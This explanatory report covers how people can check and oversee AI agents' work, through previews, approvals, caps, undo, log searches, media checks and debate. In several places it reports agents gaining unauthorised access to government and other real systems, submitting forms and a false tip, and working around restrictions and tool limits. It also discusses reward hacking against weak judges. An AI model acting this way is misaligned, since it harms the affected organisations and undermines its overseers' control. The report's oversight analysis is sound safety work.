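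OpenAI later told the agency responsible that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access. Even an accurate summary of medical spending would not lead a reader to suspect that there was a new file on a government server.

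| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the action | 18 July | 19 June |
| Company had identified it | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Company notified the organisation affected | 7 October | 10 September |
| Days from action to notice | 81 | 83 |

OpenAI sent its notice to the Australian agency's inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours, and the agency didn't confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026).

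### Previews and how they go stale

An agent can often split an action into two steps, first preparing a preview for a person to inspect and then acting after approval. This works if the second step does what the preview showed and the action is still appropriate by then.

The simplest preview is a draft message. If the agent leaves its reply in the drafts folder, a caseworker can read the exact words and check the recipients and attachments. The caseworker's approval covers the message only if the agent can't edit it afterwards. Even without an edit, the recipients and linked content can change after approval, because an address such as "all volunteers" reaches whoever is on the list when the message is sent, and a link to a shared document opens the latest version. The draft can also become out of date if a colleague answers the applicant before it is sent.

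An agent can also fill in a form and leave it unsubmitted. The reviewer can check the visible fields, but not what the website will do with the values. The site may add a charge on the next page, or save each answer as the agent types it, which sends the data even if the form is never submitted. A filled-in form can also become outdated within minutes, because sessions expire and many shops don't hold an item or its price until the customer pays.

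This method also relies on the agent to stop. The Associated Press describes another case that Anthropic disclosed, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping beforehand. It is safer for the tool that controls the browser to block submission until a person approves it.

Changes to servers have a more exact preview. Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, creates and alters servers, databases and networks to match a description in text files. Its "plan" command compares the description with what exists and lists what it would create, change or destroy. Its "apply" command makes the changes. Suppose the charity asks an agent to encrypt its database. The agent's diff adds one line, which turns encryption on. Some cloud databases can be encrypted only at creation, so the plan, in simplified form, might be:

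```
-/+ database "applications"
      encrypted: false -> true   # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform would delete the database, along with every application in it, and create an empty one. A reviewer could easily miss this in the diff, but the last line of the plan shows it clearly.

If the reviewer saves the plan to a file and applies that file, Terraform carries out only the actions in it. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own records of the infrastructure have changed since the plan was made, but this check can miss a change someone made by hand on the cloud provider's website. If someone runs "apply" without the saved file, Terraform makes a new plan, which may differ from the one the reviewer read. Even a current plan can fail partway, for example if the provider refuses to create a server because the charity has reached its quota. Terraform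 doesn't automatically undo the steps it has already completed.

A database migration is a script that changes how a database is organised, for example by splitting one address field into street and postcode. A charity can first run it on a recent copy of its database. This shows whether the script works on that data and roughly how long it takes, and the reviewer can query the result. Suppose the migration also requires every applicant to have a different email address. It succeeds on Sunday's copy, but on Monday a couple applies with a shared email address, and the real migration fails. Some databases then undo the whole script, while others keep the steps that had finished. The copy also has no visitors, so the test won't show the effect on applicants trying to save their forms if the script locks the table for four minutes.

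A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. This is a real action with limited reach, so it can reveal faults that depend on real data and devices, which a sandbox may lack. But a small group can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a proportion p of applications, the chance that n applications all avoid it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

provided each application is equally likely to be affected, independently of the others. For a fault that affects one application in 500, a release to 100 applicants has about an 82% chance of showing nothing wrong. The charity would need about 1,500 applications for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

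The results of a staged release become unreliable when the users or the load change. Running the form during a quiet week in March can't show how it behaves on the last day of a rent scheme. The old and new versions may also share a database, so the old version may be unable to open a draft that an applicant saved in the new one.

### Deleting 212 drafts

Suppose the charity keeps drafts for thirty days after an applicant last opens them. On Monday, it asks an agent to delete the expired ones. The agent finds 212 and sends the list to a caseworker, who checks and approves it on Thursday. By then, six of the applicants have reopened their drafts, and nine other drafts have passed the thirty-day limit.

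| What the agent deletes on Thursday | Drafts deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on Monday's list | 212 | Six applicants lose forms they are working on |
| Everything that has now expired | 215 | Nine drafts disappear without review |
| Drafts on the list that are still expired | 206 | Every deleted draft meets the rule and has approval |

The first version does the most harm, but it deletes 212 drafts, the number the caseworker approved. A reviewer who checked only the count would accept this version and might question the best one.

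The third version needs two conditions, one for the approval and one for the current state of each draft:

```
DELETE FROM drafts
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM approved_list)
  AND last_opened < now() - interval '30 days';
```

In this command, the database checks the date as part of the deletion. The agent shouldn't check the dates in an earlier step, because an applicant could return before it deletes the drafts. The same approach works for other actions. A caseworker could approve buying a printer "if it still costs no more than £120", or sending a reply "if nobody else has answered". The program that carries out the action has to check the condition, or the condition has no effect.

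### Asking at the moment of action

When an action can't wait three days or has no useful preview, the agent can ask for permission immediately before acting, which leaves little time for the facts to change. This only works if someone is available and reads the request.

People who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Suppose the charity's agent asks a caseworker for permission 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do harm. The caseworker then sees a harmful request about once every ten working days. Reading each request for 30 seconds takes 50 minutes a day. If the caseworker gets bored, reads only one request in five and approves the rest unread, about 80% of the harmful requests will go through.

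Sending the caseworker fewer requests might solve this, though asking for more discipline probably won't. If 95 of the 100 daily requests are for commands that run inside a sandbox and can't affect anyone else, the charity can allow those automatically. The caseworker can then read the other five in two and a half minutes and still see every action with outside effects.

The wording of the approval request also matters. "Allow the agent to run cleanup.py?" gives the caseworker almost nothing to judge. "Permanently delete 206 drafts?" is much better, as long as the number comes from the database. A request the agent writes is only its account of what it is about to do, so the caseworker may approve one action while the agent performs another.

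A program can also check actions, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier like this can stop an attack within seconds, but it might have missed the Philadelphia tip, because the model in that case was supposed to be using the web, where submitting a form is ordinary.

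### Limits on what the agent can do

Anthropic's instructions for that run listed what the model must not do but didn't mention submitting forms. A list of what the agent may do is usually safer, because anything left off it stays forbidden. The charity might let its agent submit forms only on the test copy of its own site.

Written instructions may not be enough, however. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits in one of its own tools. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction that blocks a task instead of stopping. An agent that does this may also try to work around a refused request, so the limit has to hold even if the agent tries to get past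 it. For example, the charity could give the agent a database account that can read applications but not delete them or, if its mail system allows it, a mail account that can save drafts but not send them.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent a repeat of the false tip, but the evaluations can't measure how models behave on live websites, so Anthropic has to rely on copies of them.

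A cap limits the damage from actions the agent is allowed to take. The charity needs a monthly limit as well as a £50 limit per purchase, because 40 purchases at £50 cost £2,000. Subscriptions need a separate rule, since a small first payment can commit the charity to a year of payments.

Caps can limit actions as well as spending. If an agent can take at most r actions an hour and someone checks its work every t hours, it can take at most r × t actions before anyone notices a problem. With a limit of ten emails an hour and a check every morning, a faulty agent can send 240 bad emails. Checking twice a day or halving the hourly limit would reduce that to 120. A cap helps much less when a single action can do serious harm; in Philadelphia, one false tip was enough to cause trouble.

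### Repairing a service while people are using it

Live repairs are especially hard to reproduce in a sandbox because the fault may exist only in the running system. Suppose a charity's form starts returning errors. The agent restarts the server, the errors stop, and the agent reports that it fixed the problem. It changed no code, so there is no diff to review.

The errors may have stopped for several reasons. Perhaps the program had slowly filled the server's memory, in which case the restart has only delayed the errors by a few days. Perhaps the postcode service was down and has recovered. Perhaps most applicants have gone to bed, and the errors will return when they start using the site again in the morning. The restart may also have erased evidence held in memory.

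A careful agent would save the logs and, if possible, a snapshot that includes the memory before changing anything. It would then try the change that is easiest to reverse. If the errors began just after a new release, that usually means returning to the previous one. A "healthy" status one minute after a restart is weak evidence that the repair worked. A reviewer can compare the error rate before and after the repair at similar levels of traffic, and check again the next day.

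Returning to the previous release restores the code but not the data, so drafts already saved in a new format stay in that format. Restoring the whole database from a backup would fix the format but erase everything applicants have entered since the backup. Undoing a change is likely to damage more of other people's work the longer the charity waits.

### Undo, and whether agents use it

Some systems make actions easier to undo by delaying the irreversible step. A deleted file goes to a trash folder for a few weeks, and some mail programs hold each message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it. The charity could hide expired drafts for two weeks before erasing them, so an applicant who complained in time would not lose the draft.

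An undo feature helps only if someone notices the mistake and uses the feature correctly. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate desktop computers can do this. They collected runs in which an agent had completed its task, and kept those that succeeded every time they replayed the same actions. They then returned to a point partway through a run, led the agent off course, and allowed it at most ten steps to get back.

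Bang and colleagues judged each recovery by replaying the rest of the original actions from wherever the agent ended up. The recovery counted only if those actions still completed the task and the recovered screen matched the original. Comparing screens alone would have missed hidden changes, such as one to a settings file. After an agent restores deleted drafts, the charity could run a similar test by opening a draft in a test copy, editing it and submitting it. This would be a better check than only seeing that the drafts are back in the list.

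Agents rarely tried to restore the earlier state on their own. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest openly available agent in the study, succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Success rates were nearly 18 percentage points higher on average when the researchers told the agents to recover and showed them the state to return to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the agents that improved most, but they still often failed. Newer models may do better.

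A poor attempt at recovery can make things worse. When Bang and colleagues added recovery attempts to full tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. These figures come from two runs of each version, so differences this small could be due to chance. In one failure, an agent was changing a document's font when a failed recovery left a terminal window covering the screen. The agent carried on as if the font menu were still open and scrolled down to look for Times New Roman.

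In these tests, the computer could always be returned to an earlier state, and nobody else was using it. An agent that has emailed the wrong applicant can't undo the email. It can apologise and ask the applicant to delete the message, but the applicant has still seen someone else's details. After an action like this, the agent should stop and tell a person at once, because any attempt to fix the problem would also have effects outside the sandbox.

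### Searching the records afterwards

If an unwanted action gets past every other check, someone has to find it in the records. This is hard even for the company that holds them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic noticed in August, while preparing material for METR, that the search had missed a group of transcripts. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

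Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic published these figures on 9 September and discovered the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. The two findings don't conflict, because Anthropic considers the later cases much less severe. But a search designed to find break-ins may miss a neatly completed form, and a reader who heard only that the company had searched 481 million transcripts might have assumed it had found everything.

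OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. On 16 September, it published six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. A framework like this can shorten the delay between finding an incident and reporting it. In the Medicare case, that delay made up about 29 of the 83 days. The rest passed before OpenAI had documented the breach internally.

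The charity has far fewer records to search, and some of the best ones don't come from the agent. The charity's mail server lists every message sent, its bank lists every payment, and its database can log every deletion. A caseworker could compare these lists with the agent's report each morning, starting with any action the report omits.

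## Designs, sound, video, games and physical work

A caseworker at a charity can compare an agent's report with a bank's list of payments because both are text. But no list can show whether a poster, a radio appeal, a short film or a ramp for the charity's front door is good. The right way to check these depends on whether a file contains the finished result.

An image, song or film is complete once a program has rendered it, meaning turned the file into a picture or sound. The reviewer needs the right program and fonts, and enough time to look at or listen to all of it. Live access to the agent's machine adds little, since the public will see a poster, for example, on a wall rather than in the agent's editor.

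Games, interactive models and machine parts also come as files, but some of their faults appear only in use. In the game that Anthropic's agents built, one level had a wall too high to jump, and a picture of the level wouldn't show whether a player could clear it. To find such faults, the reviewer has to play the game, turn the model around, or fit the part to whatever it joins.

When a robot packs food parcels or an agent directs a laboratory procedure, the result is physical, and logs and videos only record it. To judge the result, someone has to open a parcel or measure the sample.

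### A poster with invisible words

Suppose the charity asks for a poster with "Help with rent" in black on a yellow bar. The agent delivers an SVG file, a common format that describes a picture in text:

```
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" viewBox="0 0 200 100">
  <text x="20" y="50" fill="black">Help with rent</text>
  <rect x="10" y="30" width="180" height="30" fill="#ffd200"/>
</svg>
```

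A reviewer who reads this will find the right colours and the right words, spelled correctly and placed inside the bar. But the poster shows a plain yellow bar, because SVG draws shapes in the order the file lists them, so the bar comes after the words and covers them. Swapping the two lines fixes it. Someone who knows the rule could find the fault in these four lines, but probably not in a real poster with 3,000. Anyone who looks at the rendered picture will see it at once.

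A rendered picture can also be misleading. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a project in which a client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. The picture and the model were both ordinary files, so to discover this the reviewer needed only a program that opens 3D models and the skill to use it, not access to the agent's machine.

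Agents often deliver files without looking at them. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found black squares in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work. They then gave the agent new instructions, which included converting its files to images, checking the layout and avoiding unusual characters. The share of runs in which the agent inspected images of its files rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared, though avoiding unusual characters may explain part of that improvement. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%, so the agent must have overlooked many faults in the images or failed to fix them.

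### What a program can measure

Programs can check some properties of a design or recording exactly. For example, guidelines for accessible websites define the contrast between two colours as

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. The poster's black and yellow have a ratio of about 14.5, so a program that takes the two colours from the file will pass a poster with no visible words. It should measure the rendered image instead.

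| Check | A fault it can catch | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The file opens and has the requested length | An empty file, or a film that stops after eight seconds | Whether the film holds anyone's attention |
| Dimensions | An A4 poster when the charity asked for A3 | Whether the layout suits the size |
| Contrast | Pale grey words on white | Whether people notice the words in a busy picture |
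| Loudness | A radio appeal much quieter than the programme around it | Whether the music drowns out the speaker |
| Collisions | A door that swings into a sink | Whether the room is pleasant to use |
| Reachability in a game | An exit that no sequence of jumps can reach | Whether the level is fun |

The simplest checks are worth running first. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports why graders rejected agents' work on freelance projects. Files were corrupted or unusable in 17.6% of the deliverables, and parts were missing or unfinished in 35.7%, including videos that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. A program could catch many of these faults before a person opened anything. It would catch much less of the poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings and robotic voice-overs, which was the most common problem at 45.6%. Inconsistencies affected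 14.8% of deliverables, for example a house that looked different from one view to the next.

An audio file can have the correct loudness and still be badly mixed. European broadcasters aim for the same average level in every programme, using a scale that roughly follows human hearing. A radio appeal can match that level exactly while its music is loud and its speaker almost inaudible, because the scale measures the voice and music together. If the agent also supplies them as separate tracks, a program can compare their levels. A person still has to listen to judge whether the speaker sounds sincere.

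Machine parts also have to fit together. Suppose an agent designs a plastic peg, 8.0 mm wide, for an 8.1 mm hole in the charity's leaflet rack. The design passes a collision check because the drawing shows a 0.1 mm gap. But if the charity's 3D printer is accurate only to plus or minus 0.1 mm, a peg can come out at 8.1 mm and its hole at 8.0 mm. If every size within that range is equally likely and the two vary independently, one pair in eight won't fit.

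A program can make this calculation too if it has the printer's accuracy, which the drawing doesn't include. The drawing also doesn't show whether a cheap batch of plastic will make the peg snap after a month of use. The charity can learn that only by printing a few racks and loading them with leaflets.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to measure how often agents can complete this kind of work from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with the company Scale AI. The index contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including product design, architecture, animation, audio and games. Most are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers. Each project comes with the brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours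 and cost $200.

Three graders compare the agent's version of each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but switched to an overall judgment because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Graders inspect each project in a browser, using a website that displays dozens of file types. The researchers excluded projects with files the website couldn't show. They also excluded work that takes effect slowly, such as improving a site's position in search results. Graders had up to 20 minutes for each project and took 11.4 minutes on average. That is long enough to notice a bad voice-over, but they might miss a fault in a game's fifth level.

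When RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety later published results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, lists the newest scores:

| Agent's model | Projects with acceptable work |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
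| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |

The top two models are one project apart out of 240. The rise since launch is far too large to be chance, but better models may not explain all of it. Starting with GPT-5.5, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the money ran out.

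The graders in the original study agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work was unacceptable, so they could agree often by rejecting almost everything. If two graders each accepted 3% of projects at random, they would agree about 94% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show whether graders agreed on the few projects that deserved to pass.

Graders also compared pairs of agents' deliverables, choosing the better one or calling a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers, and preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect graders to agree less often on whether to accept a deliverable as agents' work becomes more complex, though more experienced graders and longer sessions might offset this.

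### Professional documents compared blind

GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by people with an average of 14 years' experience. The products include slide decks, spreadsheets, design files, audio and video. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked an agent's version against a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

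Hiding who made a design prevents graders from marking it down just because an AI made it. RLI doesn't do this, and its graders know which version is the professional's. GDPval does, but its graders could sometimes guess who made the work because each company's models had a recognisable style and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between two graders by giving full credit for the same verdict, half credit if only one called a tie, and none if they picked opposite winners. Experts scored 71% with each other, while two people choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would score about 56%. The verdict therefore depends a good deal on who does the grading, and anyone relying on a single expert's verdict on a design should probably ask a second expert.

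In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI published no GDPval result for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports more recent results from the company's own version of the test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Elo ratings rank models by how often each beats the others. On the usual scale, a 9-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. The ratings don't show how often a client would accept the work.

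GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI, although both tests compare its work with a professional's. The kind of product seems to explain more of the gap than the length of the projects does. Many GDPval tasks end in a written document or a spreadsheet, which models handle well, while RLI has far more animation, architecture and 3D design. RLI projects take people an average of 28.9 hours, compared with 7 for GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on RLI projects that had taken people longer. The two tests also used different graders and tools, so the scores can't show how much each difference contributed.

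Both tests supply a clear brief and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such self-contained tasks would therefore not mean that AI could take over whole professions. A clear brief also gives a reviewer something to compare the work with. A charity that asks for "something warmer" may not know whether a poster is right until it sees one.

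### Models as reviewers of pictures, sound and games

Paying people to grade every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for RLI. This agent opens both versions in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of work by four earlier models, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. They then tried it on two newer models:

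| Model under review | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, these rates mean that people accepted 15 of the 240 projects and the judge accepted 43. Even if the 43 included all 15, about two-thirds of the judge's approvals were wrong.

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company could use it to see whether its agent is improving. But if an agency sent clients everything the judge approved, many of them would be unhappy. The Center for AI Safety thinks judges fail because, like the agents they grade, they are bad at operating professional software. A judge that can't operate a 3D program will accept the bathroom picture without examining the 3D model behind it. Newer agents' work may also look better without being much sounder, which would make a threshold set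 on older work too lenient.

Part of the problem is that models misperceive images. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of them, and miscounted objects in 23%.

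Images accompanied 58% of the questions, so perception was likely to cause many of the errors. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some model had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models misread ordinary pictures. Another model sorted the errors by cause, though a second one that repeated the sorting put the visual share at 72%.

More reasoning helped little with visual questions in a test by Kelly and colleagues. They arranged the questions in groups of four similar ones and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved this score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Giving a model longer to think when it reviews a poster may therefore waste money.

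The models' counting errors were often small, with 173 of 303 answers off by one or wrong in a single element. If the charity asks for an office plan with ten desks and the agent draws nine, a model looking at the picture could easily count ten. The source file is better evidence here, because a program can list every object labelled as a desk and count them exactly. The models in the exam had no tools, so a reviewer that can zoom in, measure or query the file should do better than these results suggest.

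Occasional mistakes add up over a film. If a model reads 97% of frames correctly and its errors are independent, it will read all 20 frames in a sample correctly only about 54% of the time. The best models do better than this on the exam's visual questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the four-in-a-row measure, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%, so the choice of reviewer matters.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests how well models interpret images and videos, including cues such as a person's line of sight. The top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon, scores 55.4%. Across 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% came from misreading something visible and 41% from failing to infer something the scene implied. Only 5% came from errors in abstract reasoning.

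Models often make the same mistakes, so a second model may not catch the first one's. When at least five models failed a task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person's face points at the camera but their eyes look to the left. Four models from different companies answered three times each, and every time they answered that the person was looking at the viewer, so a majority vote would not have caught the error. *HumanSightBench* also shows a correct answer that cites the wrong part of a picture as evidence, so a reviewer's verdict can be right even when its explanation is wrong.

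In trials of candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam, people were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical ones (76%), while models showed the opposite order. This suggests that programs and models should check the measurements, spelling and arithmetic while a person looks at the result.

Sound is harder still for many automated reviewers. The evaluator for Anthropic's music program couldn't hear, and GDPval's automated grader could transcribe some speech but struggled with other sounds. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of GDPval's 220 public tasks as ungradable by this grader, for reasons including sound, missing fonts and lack of internet access. The grader's agreement with human experts was 66%, five percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other, and it was lower for work by OpenAI's own strong models. Since the grader is an OpenAI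 model, it may favour work like its own.

An agent that relies on screenshots can miss much of what happens in a real-time game. A typical desktop agent waits two to three seconds for its next screenshot, and in that time a game running at 60 frames a second draws 120 to 180 frames. A player could fall into a pit and start again between two screenshots. The Center for AI Safety lists playtesting real-time games and transcribing music among the tasks that a skilled person can do quickly but agents still can't do. Slowing a game down or letting a program control it through code helps developers find broken rules, but neither method shows whether a person can react in time or would enjoy playing.

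### Robots and laboratories

RLI and GDPval both exclude physical work. Their graders can open copies of the same file in different places, but they couldn't all inspect the same physical delivery, such as a food parcel, without being in one place.

Suppose the charity's food bank wants a robot to pack parcels. The food bank could test the robot in a simulator, watch recordings of it working, or unpack real parcels that the robot packed.

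A simulator can run thousands of packings overnight from identical starting points and record the exact position of every tin. The results depend on how well it imitates real objects. Tins are easy to simulate, but the simulator may get wrong how a half-full bag of rice sags and slides. The robot could then pass every simulated test and still drop a real bag of rice in the kitchen.

A recording of a robot handling food shows real objects, but only from the camera's position. The robot's arm may hide a jar tipping over, and no camera shows whether eggs broke inside their box. Both people and models can miss what an object hides, and Kelly and colleagues found partly hidden or overlapping objects in 16% of the failures they examined. A second camera helps with the jar, but someone has to open the box to check the eggs.

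Real trials give the best evidence about each parcel, but they are slow. After each one, a person has to unpack the parcel, check it and put everything back, because a kitchen can't be restored from a snapshot. As with a staged release, a small number of trials can easily miss a rare fault. To be reasonably sure that the robot ruins fewer than one parcel in 100, the charity would need about 300 successes in a row, which would take 25 hours at five minutes per trial.

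The charity can use the simulator to decide how to use those hours. If the simulated robot has most trouble with tall bottles, the charity can test parcels with tall bottles in the kitchen. It should also test some parcels there that the robot packed easily in the simulator. If the robot fails on those, the thousands of simulated successes are weak evidence of how well the real robot works.

In a laboratory, even the instruments' records can be wrong. Suppose an agent tells a machine to add 5 millilitres of a watery solution to a vial, and the log reads "5.0 ml dispensed". If there was an air bubble in the tube, the vial may contain less. A technician can check by weighing the vial before and after. Five millilitres of water weighs about 5 grams, so a gain of only 4.2 grams would reveal the error.

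The weight doesn't show whether the machine added the right liquid, or whether the vial stayed cold while it sat. To check the temperature, the technician needs a record made during that period, ideally by a sensor the agent doesn't control. Identifying the liquid may require a chemical test that uses up part of the sample, so the agent has to prepare enough for both the test and the experiment.

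## Overseeing agents when the reviewer is weaker or short of time

Some checks take less skill than the work they check, as when a technician weighs a vial without knowing how to design the experiment. People who oversee AI agents need more checks like this, because agents increasingly do work that their reviewers couldn't do, or finish it faster than anyone can inspect it. Scalable oversight is the problem of judging such work reliably. Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* describes the goal for software as having people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

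A weak reviewer and a busy one need different help. A caseworker who can't read code needs evidence she can understand. A programmer with 200 changes to review by Friday can understand any of them, but needs help deciding which to check closely.

Machine-checked proofs solve both problems for mathematics because a simple program can check the work of a much stronger author. Most agent work has no equivalent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank the main oversight methods for agents in real use, partly because open-ended work often lacks the individually checkable steps of mathematics.

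### Critique and debate

In critique, a second model looks for faults and the reviewer judges what it finds. This helps because confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. The charity's caseworker wouldn't discover from the code that the phone form crashes, but if a critic tells her to press "Submit" on a phone, she can see the crash herself.

OpenAI runs a critic model on all its own pull requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 found many important problems from the diff alone, but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for code review commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex cloud, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. These figures don't measure how many faults the critic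 missed.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models argue in front of a judge, each trying to win. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that holds depends on the subject and the judge.

In one example, a debater claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, and an opponent says this is wrong. The first debater then has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, so a judge who couldn't count the primes can settle the dispute by checking whether that number is prime.

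Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to one step it considers wrong. For a calculation of s simple logical steps, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits of information, or about 23 for a million steps. This assumes an opponent that never overlooks a mistake, which no real model can promise.

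Experiments with real models and judges have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. They chose correctly 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, which is a clear improvement but still not much better than guessing. AI judges didn't benefit consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

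People did not improve when they heard from only one model arguing for an assigned answer, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. An agent that presents its own finished work is in much the same position as the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' errors in earlier experiments arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

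Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate helps, using five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of debate made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests an inexpensive test a company could run before relying on a critic.

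A critic can also learn to win against correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model gradually learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Training it against a critic largely prevented this, but only once the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right.

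### When the deciding fact is in a running system

These methods work best when someone can show the judge the disputed point. If the material is too large to read, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, such as one region of a huge photograph, but only if they can't fake what they reveal. They point out that two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin.

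"AI safety via debate" describes an experiment in which two programs argued over which digit an image showed. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The experiment depended on the debaters being able to choose which pixels to show but not change their colour. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

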